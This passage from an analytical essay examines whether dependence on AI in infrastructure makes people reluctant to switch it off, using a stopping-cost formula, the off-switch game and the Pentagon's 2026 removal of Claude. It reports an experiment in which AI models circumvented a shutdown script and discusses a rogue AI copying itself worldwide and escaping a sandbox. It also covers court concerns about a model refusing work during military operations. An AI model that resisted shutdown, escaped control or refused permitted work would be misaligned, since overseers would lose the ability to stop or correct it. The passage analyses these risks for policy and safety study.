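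For experienced programmers, *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* found only industry data and self-reports, and no causal evidence. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, comes closest to a long-term record, using the practice histories of 10,419 competitive programmers from 2018 to 2025. Yao looked for signs of AI use, such as solving more problems at the first attempt. Among recent entrants who reached an international student contest that bans AI, those whose habits shifted most towards these signs tended to do better. Only people who qualify can enter the contest, so this does not mean that AI helps everyone. Yao interprets it to mean that qualifying rounds admit people who practise with AI and screen out those who let it do the work. An infrastructure operator could similarly require control-room staff to pass a test with the AI switched off.

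Pilots have worked with automation for much longer. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner et al., 2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. Their hand flying was rusty but mostly sound. They had more trouble keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, working out the next navigation step and recognising a failed instrument. If this holds elsewhere, operators would still be able to turn a valve long after losing the ability to decide which one. None of these studies tested grid operators or water plant staff, so applying them to infrastructure is still an inference.

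### Systems built around the AI

Even a fully trained crew might be unable to take over, because equipment and supply arrangements have changed to suit the AI. For example, a water company might use an AI that matches pumping to demand very precisely. After ten years, engineers might design the next treatment works with a smaller reservoir, since the AI needs less slack than people did. The company might also buy pumps without manual panels and have chemicals delivered several times a day on the AI's orders. A crew that could have run the old works by hand, with a few hours' water in reserve, could not run the new one.

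David Collingridge, who worked on technology policy at Aston University, described what he called the dilemma of control in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but know too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are clear, people have adapted other technologies to it, and changing it has become expensive and slow. He advised favoring technologies whose mistakes are cheap to correct, since nobody can foresee all the mistakes.

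The dilemma is a tendency, and it has exceptions. Governments removed lead from petrol and phased out the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, although whole industries had formed around both. In each case a substitute could do nearly the same job, and the change took years. The Pentagon's decision in 2026 to remove the AI model Claude from its systems tests whether the same can be done with AI.

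### Competitors who hold back

An organisation that foresaw all this might still go ahead because of the competitive pressure that Hendrycks and colleagues describe. They compare a company that refuses to use AI with a clothing maker that keeps its hand looms while its rivals buy industrial ones. They also expect a feedback loop, in which AIs make society's problems so fast and complex that more AI may be the only practical way to handle them. They call the resulting loss of skill enfeeblement, and it is one route to the gradual disempowerment that other writers fear. In their clearest example, two opposing militaries each hand decisions to machines because the other side's machines are too fast for human commanders, although both would prefer less automation.

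This mechanism is weaker in the services where it matters most to the scenario. Water companies and grid operators usually have no rivals in their area. Their pressure comes instead from tight budgets and from regulators who compare their costs with those of similar companies. This can also lead them to close an old control room, but a regulator who sets the allowed costs can include the cost of a fallback. The historical cases that Hendrycks and colleagues cite, among them the Ford Pinto's exploding fuel tank and the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, show companies cutting corners on safety to keep up with rivals, but they don't show customers becoming unable to do without the product.

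### How far AI runs infrastructure today

Conventional software has run parts of the power grid for decades, adjusting generators every few seconds. The newer question is how much of such work large general-purpose models do. Thapa and colleagues, who reviewed 226 sources, describe AI in energy, water, transport, communications, health care and finance. They name mostly advisory uses for defending these services, such as sorting alarms, summarising incidents, looking into anomalies and training operators. In their worked example, a grid company's AI assistant recommends a switching action and a human operator accepts it.

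Their survey is about security, and its sources reflect that focus. They coded 157 sources as relevant to new means of attack and defence, 40 to who has effective control, and 23 to failures that spread between systems. They warn that these counts measure what people have published, not how often anything happens. Nobody appears to have published a reliable count of the control rooms where an AI acts without approval, so the extent of delegation in 2026 is largely unknown. Staff also troubleshoot and write code with chatbots that their employers have not approved, which an official inventory would miss.

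Advice can turn into control without any change in permissions. Thapa and colleagues describe operators who accept a plausible recommendation because they are tired, short of time and missing information, and they therefore distinguish nominal control from effective control. Sometimes the permissions change as well. In 2016, DeepMind's AI recommended cooling settings for Google's data centres, and the operators decided whether to apply them. In 2018, DeepMind let the AI apply the settings itself, partly because carrying out its recommendations took the operators too much effort. The operators set limits on what it may do and can take back control at any time. In 2022, an AI from the Japanese company Yokogawa ran a distillation column at a chemical plant for 35 days without human intervention, and the plant adopted it permanently the following year. Both systems do a narrow, well-understood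 job, and in both cases the operators could return to a conventional controller.

### The case that people will keep control

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think the drift will be slow and that people can manage it. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed society over decades. They had earlier compiled about 50 uses of software that makes decisions about people by predicting their behaviour, such as whether they will commit a crime. Most still used simple statistical methods that are decades old. One reason is safety. A hospital tool for predicting sepsis looked accurate in its maker's tests but missed two thirds of cases in practice, because it relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics.

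They prefer to build control into the system rather than have people approve every action of an AI, since the approver either stops checking or loses out to a less careful competitor. An AI gets only the permissions its task needs, its actions are reversible where possible, and it falls back to a safe state when something goes wrong. They expect supervising AI to become a growing part of human work, and the danger of handing over whole jobs to be a "natural check against ceding too much control".

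They also argue that companies compete by cutting corners on safety when they can make other people pay for accidents, and stop when regulators make the companies pay. Among makers of self-driving cars, the cautious Waymo has done well, while its more aggressive rival Cruise lost its licence and closed. They accept that social media went differently, because it was hard to prove which harms the companies had caused. Dependence looks more like social media, because the loss of a fallback causes no harm until somebody needs it, whereas a car crash is visible the same day.

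Slow adoption is weaker evidence against entrenchment than it seems. Narayanan and Kapoor recount that electric power brought factories little benefit for nearly forty years, until owners redesigned the whole building around the production line. That redesign also made it impractical to return to steam. In a 2025 article in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they cite air traffic control as an example of how hard adoption can be, because it still uses mid-twentieth-century technology. If an institution takes decades to adopt an AI, removing it could take as long.

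Their reply is stronger on control by design. An AI with narrow permissions and a working conventional controller underneath it never becomes the only system that can do the job. Bainbridge's objection still applies to the supervisors, who need the skills that the AI has taken over. Much also depends on whether anyone pays for the design. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), Narayanan and Kapoor make resilience, the capacity to withstand and recover from harm, their main defence against the misuse of AI. They concede that governments have an underwhelming record of investing in it.

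### Using AI to maintain the fallback

AI could also slow the loss of skill. In the Norwegian trial, inexperienced doctors found more polyps with the software and did at least as well without it as they had before. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, report that doctors who trained with AI did better in their later colonoscopies than doctors who trained conventionally. The study was retrospective and compared only six doctors, so the difference may be due to the doctors rather than the training. In a control room, an AI could invent a new fault for every drill, simulate the failing plant, and question retiring engineers about what they never wrote down.

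The results on fractions suggest that such a tool should give hints rather than answers. An assistant that explains its reasoning and then makes the operator choose would slow the work down, even on days when nothing goes wrong. The training materials would also have to work without the AI that produced them. If a simulator depends on the AI, the crew can't use it during an outage, although they would keep what they had already learned from it.

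### What each side should expect to see

| Measurement | If dependence is building up | If people keep control by design |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly drill on the fallback | It carries a smaller share of the service each time | The share holds steady or rises |
| Staff tested without the AI | They do worse than similar staff who never had it, and weeks of practice do not close the gap | Any gap is small and closes with practice |
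| The AI's permissions | They widen from advice to action, and approval becomes a formality | They stay narrow longest where errors are most dangerous |
| Cost and time to replace the AI | Both rise with each year of use | Operators change suppliers without a long interruption |
| Organisations that keep a fallback | They lose money or customers and give it up | Regulators require it of everyone, so it costs no one an advantage |

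Narayanan and Kapoor say that the adoption rate of new AI applications is a key figure to watch. It would show whether regulators have time to act, but it cannot settle the disagreement about dependence, because a slow rise is consistent with both views. The drill and the replacement cost distinguish the two views better. Satellite navigation is a mixed precedent. Between two British estimates of the cost of an outage, wider use added about as much as better backups took away. An operator could start making the same kind of estimate for an AI in its first year, while people who remember the old method can still run the drill.

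## What stopping costs, and why an off switch may go unused

A yearly drill on the fallback would also give operators a first estimate of how much disruption switching off the AI would cause. The third premise, reluctance to stop, depends on the size of that disruption. Officials who distrust an AI can turn it off if the disruption would be small, but if it would be large they need a strong reason, which they may not get in time.

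### A formula for the cost of stopping

In its simplest form, the cost of stopping is

C = v(1 − f)R

where v is the loss per day if nobody had any service, f is the fallback capacity, and R is the replacement time in days. Suppose a region would lose $1 billion a day with no service at all. If the fallback delivers 20% of normal service and full replacement takes 30 days, stopping costs 1 × 0.8 × 30 = $24 billion. If the fallback delivers 80% and replacement takes 7 days, it costs 1 × 0.2 × 7 = $1.4 billion.

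The AI does the same work in both cases, so the seventeenfold difference in cost comes entirely from the preparations around it. The better fallback cuts the cost by a factor of four, and the faster replacement cuts it by slightly more than four. An operator who could afford only one of these improvements would still reduce the cost from $24 billion to about $6 billion.

Replacing an AI can take longer than building a substitute. Gruetzemacher warns that if people restore the systems they shut down before they have dealt with a hostile AI, they will face the same problem again. They would therefore have to extend the outage while investigators checked that the threat was gone, so stopping an AI suspected of hostility may cause more disruption than stopping one that has merely broken down.

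### Where the simple form fails

The formula treats every day of an outage as equally costly. In practice the daily loss can rise as hospital generators run out of fuel, shops sell their last stock, and firms that cannot trade go bankrupt. If the daily loss began at $1 billion and rose by $100 million each day, the 30-day case would cost about $60 billion instead of $24 billion, while the 7-day case would still cost under $2 billion. The daily loss can also fall as people adapt. In the British estimates for satellite navigation, a seven-day outage costs less per day than a one-day outage. An operator with good data could instead add up the loss for each day separately.

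The US Department of Transportation values a prevented death at more than $13 million when it assesses safety rules. By that measure, a shutdown that killed 1,000 people would add over $13 billion to the cost of stopping the AI. This probably understates how heavily the deaths would weigh on the person who gave the order, because she would have caused them rather than failed to prevent them.

The three terms also depend on one another. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes how a communications failure can delay emergency crews, which then makes the failure worse. Backups that look separate may rely on the same network. An estimate that treats each sector alone will therefore be too low, because the replacement time for water, for example, depends on whether the engineers have power and telephones.

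If switching off the AI destroys the only copy of some records, full service never returns. R is then infinite, so the formula is useless. The operator has to value the records separately and add that value to the cost of the outage.

### When stopping pays

Let L be the loss that the AI may cause if people leave it running, and p the probability that it does. The expected loss from continuing is pL. Stopping pays when

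pL > C, or p > C/L

If the loss avoided by stopping (L) is $1,000 billion, a stop that costs $24 billion pays off when the probability of that loss (p) is above 2.4%. If stopping costs $1.4 billion, the threshold is 0.14%.

The rule assumes that stopping removes all of the danger. If the same loss still has probability q after the shutdown, stopping is worthwhile only when (p − q)L > C. If the shutdown only halved the probability of the loss, p would have to exceed 4.8% in the expensive case. The rule also treats a sure loss of $24 billion and a 2.4% chance of losing $1,000 billion as equally bad, but many people would pay extra to avoid the risk of the larger loss.

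Following the rule produces many false alarms. If an official stopped AIs exactly at the 2.4% threshold, about 41 of every 42 would be harmless. Each decision would be sensible given what she knew, but nearly all would later look like expensive mistakes.

Gruetzemacher makes the same comparison in words. He thinks leaders should shut down power and production across whole countries only when the threat exceeds the near-certain, catastrophic harm of doing so. He also asks for extremely high-confidence verification and the highest level of political authority. Demanding high confidence makes sense when C is close to L, since a shutdown that costs $600 billion to prevent a loss of $1,000 billion is worthwhile only if the loss is more than 60% likely without it. If people applied the same standard to cheaper shutdowns, they would leave many AIs running that they ought to stop. Even for the largest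 shutdowns, Gruetzemacher admits that leaders are unlikely to reach high confidence quickly.

### How entrenchment raises the threshold

As staff, skills and equipment adapt to the AI, f falls and R rises. The figures in this table are invented, and L stays at $1,000 billion throughout.

| Years of use | Fallback capacity | Replacement time | Cost of stopping | Stopping pays if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
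| 0 | 80% | 7 days | $1.4 billion | 0.14% |
| 5 | 50% | 18 days | $9 billion | 0.9% |
| 10 | 20% | 30 days | $24 billion | 2.4% |
| 15 | 10% | 60 days | $54 billion | 5.4% |

The threshold rises only if C grows faster than L. An AI that takes over more services can also do more damage, so L grows too, but the two are likely to grow at different rates. For example, if staff forget how to run a water plant, C rises even though the AI's job there and the harm it could do stay the same.

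Waiting for better evidence can therefore backfire. Suppose that in year five an official puts p at 1%. The expected loss from continuing is $10 billion and stopping costs $9 billion, so stopping is slightly better. She waits for more evidence. By year ten the evidence against the AI has grown, and she puts p at 2%. The expected loss has doubled to $20 billion, but stopping now costs $24 billion, so she leaves the AI on.

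Waiting is still the right choice when it will soon show whether the AI is dangerous. Suppose there is a 1% chance that it is, and a one-year investigation would find out for certain. A dangerous AI has a one-in-ten chance of causing the $1,000 billion loss during that year, which adds $1 billion to the expected cost of waiting. There is also about a 1% chance that the investigation finds danger and the official has to stop the AI at a cost of perhaps $11 billion, which adds about $0.1 billion. Waiting therefore costs about $1.1 billion on average, against $9 billion for stopping immediately. The delay in the previous example did harm because it took five years and brought only slightly better evidence.

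### If the possible loss is a global catastrophe

A critic could say that $1,000 billion is far too small a value for L, because the argument is about global catastrophe, and a loss that large justifies switching the AI off even if p is tiny. Stix and colleagues value an existential catastrophe at $550 trillion. If L is that large, a shutdown costing $24 billion is worthwhile when p is above about 1 in 23,000, and one costing $1.4 billion is worthwhile when p is above about 1 in 390,000. Nobody could honestly claim to know that the probability was that low for a powerful AI running essential services.

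The decision to stop the AI depends on p − q, where p is the chance of catastrophe if it keeps running and q is the chance if it is stopped, including catastrophes caused by the shutdown itself, the substitute system or tired people working by hand. When p is one in a hundred thousand, an official cannot tell whether p or q is larger. Philosophers discuss the general problem as Pascal's mugging, in which someone can demand anything by promising or threatening a large enough outcome, however unlikely it is. If such a small chance of catastrophe justified stopping the AI, it could also justify stopping almost any system, including the AI's replacement.

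The critic's argument is much stronger when there is specific evidence against the AI, such as engineers catching it falsifying its reports. If such evidence raised p − q to 1 in 1,000, the expected loss would be $550 billion, more than twenty times the cost of the expensive shutdown. People ought to stop the AI in that case, and most who did the calculation would agree, but the third premise is a prediction about what they would actually do.

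### Why people may still not stop

Evidence of danger is likely to be disputed. *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, by the philosopher David Thorstad (2026), examines an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues on whether AI models resist being switched off. The researchers gave thirteen models a list of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would run a script to shut them down. The three most capable models got round the shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. When the researchers told the models to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 0% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and 2% for its o3, but only to 72% for xAI's Grok 4. Telling the models that this instruction took priority over all others brought Grok 4's rate down to 2%.

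Thorstad objects that this was one study of one task in which nothing serious was at stake, and that a single model caused most of the remaining trouble. Researchers at Google DeepMind found that three models stopped resisting when told how they should let themselves be shut down. An official deciding whether to black out a region on such evidence would find respectable experts on both sides. If Thorstad is right, people have less reason to fear that an AI will disobey an order to stop, but stopping it would do just as much harm.

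The harm from a shutdown is immediate, and everybody can see who caused it. The benefit is avoiding a disaster that nobody can prove would have happened. In 1976 the US government vaccinated more than 40 million people against a swine flu epidemic that never came, and stopped when some of them developed a rare paralysis. The head of the Centers for Disease Control lost his job a few months later. An official who remembers a case like that may want p to be far above the threshold before she acts.

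Often no single person can decide to shut the system down. A grid operator, a ministry and a supplier may each wait for another to act first, because whoever acts first takes the blame.

The policy research institute RAND has watched people face a similar decision in an exercise. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four sessions in which players acted as members of the US National Security Council. Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former officials and the rest were analysts. In the scenario, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, water and power had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. In the second round, the players learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried it out.

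Players in all four sessions doubted that the United States could shut down the affected systems on a wide scale. They asked for ways to switch off only the riskiest ones, a list of the infrastructure to unplug first, and estimates of the side effects on society. They were in effect asking for the value of C in the formula, which nobody could give them. They also said the government would need help from the companies that make and run the equipment.

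The exercise is also evidence against the third premise. Players said that uncertainty about further attacks would push them towards more aggressive action, even if that action was disruptive. People may be quick to stop an AI that is visibly killing people, but they are more likely to hesitate over one that works well on most days and may be doing harm that nobody can yet measure. The sessions lasted two hours and involved no real power cuts, so they are weak evidence of how the same officials would act under real pressure.

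### Banks that were too big to fail

Governments have faced a similar choice over large banks. A big bank moves other people's payments and holds other banks' deposits, so closing it hurts many people who had no part in its mistakes. In May 1984, depositors were pulling their money out of Continental Illinois, one of the ten largest banks in the United States. Regulators promised that none of its depositors or other creditors would lose anything, partly because about 2,300 smaller banks kept money there. That September, an official told Congress that regulators would not let any of the eleven largest banks fail. Congressman Stewart McKinney said there was now a new kind of bank, called "too big to fail".

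Congressional staff later calculated that, at plausible rates of loss, few if any of the smaller banks would have gone under. The regulators may therefore have overestimated the harm that stopping would do, but they had only days to decide. In September 2008 the US government did let a large investment bank, Lehman Brothers, fail. Credit markets froze, and a day later the Federal Reserve agreed to lend the insurer AIG up to $85 billion. Economists still disagree about how much of the crisis Lehman's bankruptcy caused, but it made officials far less willing to risk another such failure.

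Rescuing a large bank can also make another rescue more likely. If lenders expect the government to step in, they charge the bank less interest, which helps it grow, so its failure would do more damage. An AI vendor whose product nobody dares to switch off would have a similar advantage, and less reason to fix its faults.

The comparison is weaker in other respects. A central bank can create money overnight, but grid operators take time to train. The United States also took almost 80% of the insurer AIG and replaced its chief executive, so the business kept running under new direction. Doing the same with an AI would mean correcting or replacing the model while the service continued, which requires someone who knows how. Some rescues also look right in hindsight, since the US Treasury got back more than it had invested in the banks. Reluctance to stop is not always a mistake, and since 2008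 governments have tried to reduce the need for rescues by requiring large banks to plan their own wind-down.

### The off-switch game

Researchers who study off switches have mostly asked whether the machine will let people use them. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) presents the best-known model. A robot is considering a plan that would be worth U to a human. The robot wants whatever is best for her, but it does not know what U is. It can carry out the plan at once, bypassing the off switch, which gives her U. It can switch itself off, which gives her 0. Or it can tell her the plan and wait for her to let it proceed or switch it off.

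A rational human switches the robot off exactly when U is below 0. Suppose the robot thinks the plan has an 80% chance of being worth 10 and a 20% chance of being worth −20. Acting at once is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 on average. Waiting is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8, because the human blocks the plan whenever it is bad. The robot's incentive to leave the switch alone is the difference between waiting and its next best option:

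Δ = E[value of waiting] − max(E[U], 0)

Here Δ is 8 − 4 = 4. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that Δ is never negative when the human is rational, and is positive whenever the robot assigns some probability to both a good and a bad outcome of the plan.

Whether the robot lets the human switch it off depends on how uncertain it is and how good her judgement is. A robot that is certain of U, the value of its action to her, gains nothing by waiting for her decision, and it loses if she might choose wrongly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not let the child switch it off. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the model to any beliefs the robot may hold and any pattern of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on just five statistics. *The AI off-switch problem as a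 signalling game* (2025) confirms that a robot with no uncertainty will disable the switch when the human's rationality is limited. Designers can't solve the problem by making the robot doubt everything, because it would then be useless. The robot produces the most value when its uncertainty matches the evidence it has.

Depending on a robot weakens people's incentive to switch it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues set the value of switching off at 0. This is harmless in a single decision, because U, the value of the robot's plan to the human, can be measured from any starting point. But if people depend on the robot, switching it off is worth −C, and the human presses the switch only when U is below −C. If C is 24, she will allow a plan that does 20 units of damage, because switching the robot off would do 24. The damage happens even though the robot behaved correctly by telling her the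 plan, waiting for her answer and leaving the switch working.

Her choice may also mislead the robot. In the game it learns about U from what she does, so if it believed switching off did no harm and she left it on, it would conclude that the plan was good, even if she only preferred the plan to a blackout. A robot that wanted to stay on would have no need to tamper with the switch once C was high enough, because she would not use it. The model covers a single decision, but dependence builds up over many. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left repeated decisions for later work.

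Making an AI eager to shut down does not solve the problem either. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026) considers giving an AI the top objective of shutting itself down, while a sandbox (an isolated computing environment) prevents it from doing so. The paper acknowledges that people might come to rely on such an AI for many things before it escaped and shut down. They would then suffer all the disruption of a shutdown on a day they had not chosen.

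### Partial measures

Instead of switching an AI off, operators can remove some of its permissions, go back to an earlier version, or give the work to another model. A partial measure can be worth its cost even when a full stop is not. Suppose the probability of disaster, p, is 2%, the loss from a disaster, L, is $1,000 billion, and a full stop costs $24 billion. The stop would cost more than the expected loss of $20 billion. Operators could instead let the AI recommend actions but not carry them out. If staff could then deliver 90% of normal service for the 30 days it took to get enough people to approve every action, the change would cost $3 billion. If it also halved the probability of disaster to 1%, it would cut the expected loss by $10 billion.

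Stix and colleagues recommend limiting an AI's permissions from the start to the minimum its task requires. They also suggest asking whether it needs each of its tools and connections, and what the worst use of each would be. Taking permissions away is harder once the AI is running a service, because the people who would have to take over that work may have left.

Going back to an earlier version is quick if the operator has kept one and the vendor still supports it. This helps with a fault introduced by the last update, but not with a flaw that every version shares, and the surrounding software may no longer work with the old version. A model from another developer is less likely to share the flaw, but the operator has to connect it to the equipment and test it. Unless this was done beforehand, R may be nearly as long as for a full stop. The backup must also be different in substance, because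 at NATS in 2023 the same flight plan stopped both the primary system and a backup running the same software.

Gruetzemacher arranges measures against a hostile AI in three classes. The mildest measures include closer monitoring and isolating particular systems. More severe measures cut off networks and computing power, and the most severe shut down critical infrastructure such as power. Each measure stays in force until people have verified that the threat is gone. Escalating in this order keeps the disruption in proportion to the danger, but it takes time, which a capable AI could use to spread or hide. A partial measure can also become an excuse to avoid a harder decision.

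### Drastic responses to an AI already out of control

If an AI has copied itself to computers around the world, switching off the original no longer helps. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025), a researcher at RAND, assessed three drastic responses. He chose options that the United States might be able to carry out alone, at short notice and with worldwide effect. The three were damaging electronics over wide areas with electromagnetic pulses from nuclear explosions in space, shutting down the global internet, and releasing specialised AI programs to hunt the rogue AI or compete with it for computing power.

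He found that none of them was likely to be reliable. The pulses would do enormous damage to infrastructure that people need, their effect on the AI is highly uncertain, and other nuclear powers might mistake them for an attack and retaliate. Shutting down the internet would disrupt essential services, and the shutdown would probably be incomplete because the network has so many alternative routes. The specialised programs would do less collateral damage, but they are speculative and people could lose control of them too. In the rule for stopping, C is immense and q may be almost as large as p.

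Vermeer therefore asks whether wrecking power and communications could do people more harm than the AI would. People might also need both to fight whatever remained of the AI. He concludes that governments should plan and coordinate before a crisis, and that preventing one matters most, because there may be no effective way to end it. He did not assess more local measures, such as cutting the power to particular data centres, which would do far less harm but would help only while people still know where the AI is running.

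## Removing Claude from the Pentagon's systems in 2026

For seven months of 2026, while the United States was at war with Iran, the Pentagon worked to remove Claude, an AI its analysts relied on. The episode provides real deadlines, instead of invented figures, for testing the third and fourth premises, reluctance to stop and entrenchment.

### What Claude did for the military

Claude is a family of AI models made by the American company Anthropic. In late 2024 Anthropic became the first AI company to clear the Pentagon's requirements for classified networks, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* Until early 2026, Claude was the only large language model publicly known to run on those networks.

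Much of that work took place inside the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main platform for organising intelligence. The software company Palantir operates Maven, which analysts use to find and sort satellite images and drone footage. Claude and other language models then processed the data for tasks such as identifying potential targets, according to a BBC report republished by MyJoyOnline. A source quoted in CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology* said Claude's main task was sifting through large numbers of intelligence reports and summarising the important parts. Pentagon programmers also wrote software with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and some of Maven's automated workflows were built with it.

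Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official now at Georgetown University, told Scientific American that the military used Claude more like a chatbot than an agent, and that it had no connection to "effectors", meaning anything that could launch a weapon. Its influence may still have been large. Mark Montgomery, a retired admiral, told CBS News that the military was processing about a thousand potential targets a day, with AI doing analysis that used to take days and a person still in the loop. At that speed, the people approving targets may have little time to question the summaries they are given.

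### From the order to the announcement

The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, without further limits set by Anthropic, which wanted its terms to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until that Friday to agree. Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026) reported that he threatened either to cut ties and declare the company a "supply chain risk", or to use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry, to make Anthropic adapt the model to the military's needs. The second option would have kept the AI and changed its terms. Hegseth could choose the first partly because the Pentagon had other suppliers. It had given contracts to four AI companies the previous summer, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026)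 quoted an official who said that xAI's Grok was ready for classified use and the others were "close".

Hegseth ordered the removal on 27 February and allowed six months. The United States and Israel attacked Iran the next day. A memo dated 6 March from the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, gave commanders 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. The memo covered systems for nuclear weapons, missile defence and cyber warfare, as well as contractors' work for the Pentagon. Only Davies could grant an exemption, and only for mission-critical work "where no viable alternative exists". That condition is close to the definition of dependence used here, so the number of exemptions she granted would be a useful measure of dependence.

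Many of the people told to remove Claude disliked the order. A Reuters report in Military Times described staff who were "slow-rolling" the replacement because they were still building workflows with Claude. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to delay, hoping the two sides would settle. Some contractors considered removing Claude in a way that would let them restore it quickly. Others complied because, as one official put it, "no one wants to end their career over this". Some staff went back to searching large data sets by hand in Microsoft Excel. Joe Saunders, who runs the contractor RunSafe Security, said that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months.

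On 10 September Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told reporters that about 90% of the work had moved to other models and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, also quotes him as saying that all the Maven work had moved "months ago". On 5 October, 220 days after Hegseth's order and 39 days after his deadline, the Pentagon told the BBC that it had stopped using Anthropic's products.

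The BBC's sources, who included former defence officials and contractors, contradicted Michael's account of Maven. They said that Claude was embedded in Maven and that the military had still been using it the week before, including for operations against Iran. Michael had a reason to describe the move as smooth, and some contractors may have had a reason to describe Claude as indispensable. Both accounts could also be partly true, if the main Maven workloads had moved while some users kept an older connection. Outsiders cannot check because the networks are classified.

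The end date is less certain than the announcement suggests. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that when Michael was asked on 20 November whether the Pentagon was using Claude at all, he answered, "Not for sort of war activities, not for our supply chain activities". He did not rule out other uses. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that in October, 17 former national security officials pointed in a court filing to the Pentagon's continued interest in Claude Mythos, a model with advanced cybersecurity skills.

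### The courts

The government had used two separate laws against Anthropic. A federal judge in California ruled for the company in one case on 27 August, but on 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the second designation by two votes to one. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to reconsider, and on 18 November the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed three major rulings that favoured the government since 2018.

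The five premises treat dependence on an AI as a reason to leave it on. The Pentagon argued that dependence on Claude was instead a reason to remove it, because the model might refuse to work during an operation and people could die as a result. The appeals court's majority took seriously the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly", in a passage quoted in Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The evidence included a case in which Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that Anthropic had since resolved such refusals, and that the government had dropped its claim that the company could manipulate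 the military's version once it was running.

### Were officials reluctant to stop?

Senior officials were not very reluctant to remove Claude. Hegseth gave the order a day before a war, when losing an intelligence tool would do the most harm, and he did not withdraw it when the fighting began. Earlier in the year, the appeals court had declined to suspend the designation, partly because the judges did not want to manage the military's choice of AI during a conflict. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that the judges weighed this concern against a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company". Lower-ranking staff delayed the removal but did not prevent it.

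On the other hand, Davies's memo warned of "potential catastrophic risks to the warfighter" but let the product stay in place for up to six months, and the military went on using it in a war. If officials believed the warning, they kept running an AI they thought was dangerous because they needed the work done, as the third premise predicts.

It is disputed whether the Pentagon believed its own warning. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) called the record behind the government's actions "slim", and the judge found that officials had wanted to make a public example of Anthropic. The appeals court, however, found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view of the risk. If the warning was mainly meant to pressure a supplier, the Pentagon gave up little safety by waiting, and its conduct is weak evidence of how it would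 treat an AI it really feared.

The phase-out also caused much smaller losses than a sudden stop would have. The formula for the losses from stopping counts the service lost from the day the AI is shut down, but the Pentagon kept Claude running while the replacements arrived. An operator can do this only if the AI is safe enough to use for another seven months.

### How entrenched was Claude?

A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that swapping one model for another is simple, and the magazine reported that it takes minutes. The work around the model took much longer. Engineers had to remove each connection separately, and the substitutes needed security reviews. Palantir had to rebuild some of Maven's software, and developers lost agents they had made to search large amounts of data.

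Users had also learned by trial and error which of Claude's answers needed a second look. Kahn, who studies people's tendency to trust machines too much, worried that they would keep checking for Claude's mistakes while the new model made different ones. An organisation that has just changed models may therefore be worse at supervising its AI for a while, even if the new model is better.

The fourth premise describes these mechanisms, but one removal cannot show that the difficulty rises with time. That would take a second removal, some years later, of an AI that had been in use longer. The Pentagon removed Claude after roughly fifteen months of use on classified networks. The removal took about seven months, well under Saunders' estimate. Kahn told the BBC that the delay showed such tools are "not just plug and play". A sceptic could reply that seven months is not long, since many large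 organisations take longer to change their accounting software.

The substitutes were also AI models. Michael said that users of Maven liked the newer versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT better than Claude, and that Grok was faster than both. He called the earlier reliance on a single model a mistake. The switch ended the dependence on one supplier but not the dependence on AI, which may be growing. One official told Vincent that staff must run work through AI at least once before bringing it into the official's office. Another said that 20 minutes with Claude at home produced as much as four hours on government systems, which lacked agents and other tools. This is one person's impression of unclassified office work, but it hints at how little an office might get done if it had to give up capable AI.

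The case differs from the scenario in three ways. Hegseth removed Claude over the terms of a contract, so nobody had to establish whether the AI was misaligned or whether its replacement had the same flaw. Competing models were available, and OpenAI signed a deal for the classified networks within hours of the blacklisting. Claude also ran no public service. The harm is hard to see if an analyst works more slowly for a month, whereas a city notices within hours if its pumps stop. The Pentagon's experience shows that a determined organisation can replace one AI with another, but not what would happen if it had to manage without any.

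### Two models withdrawn in an evening

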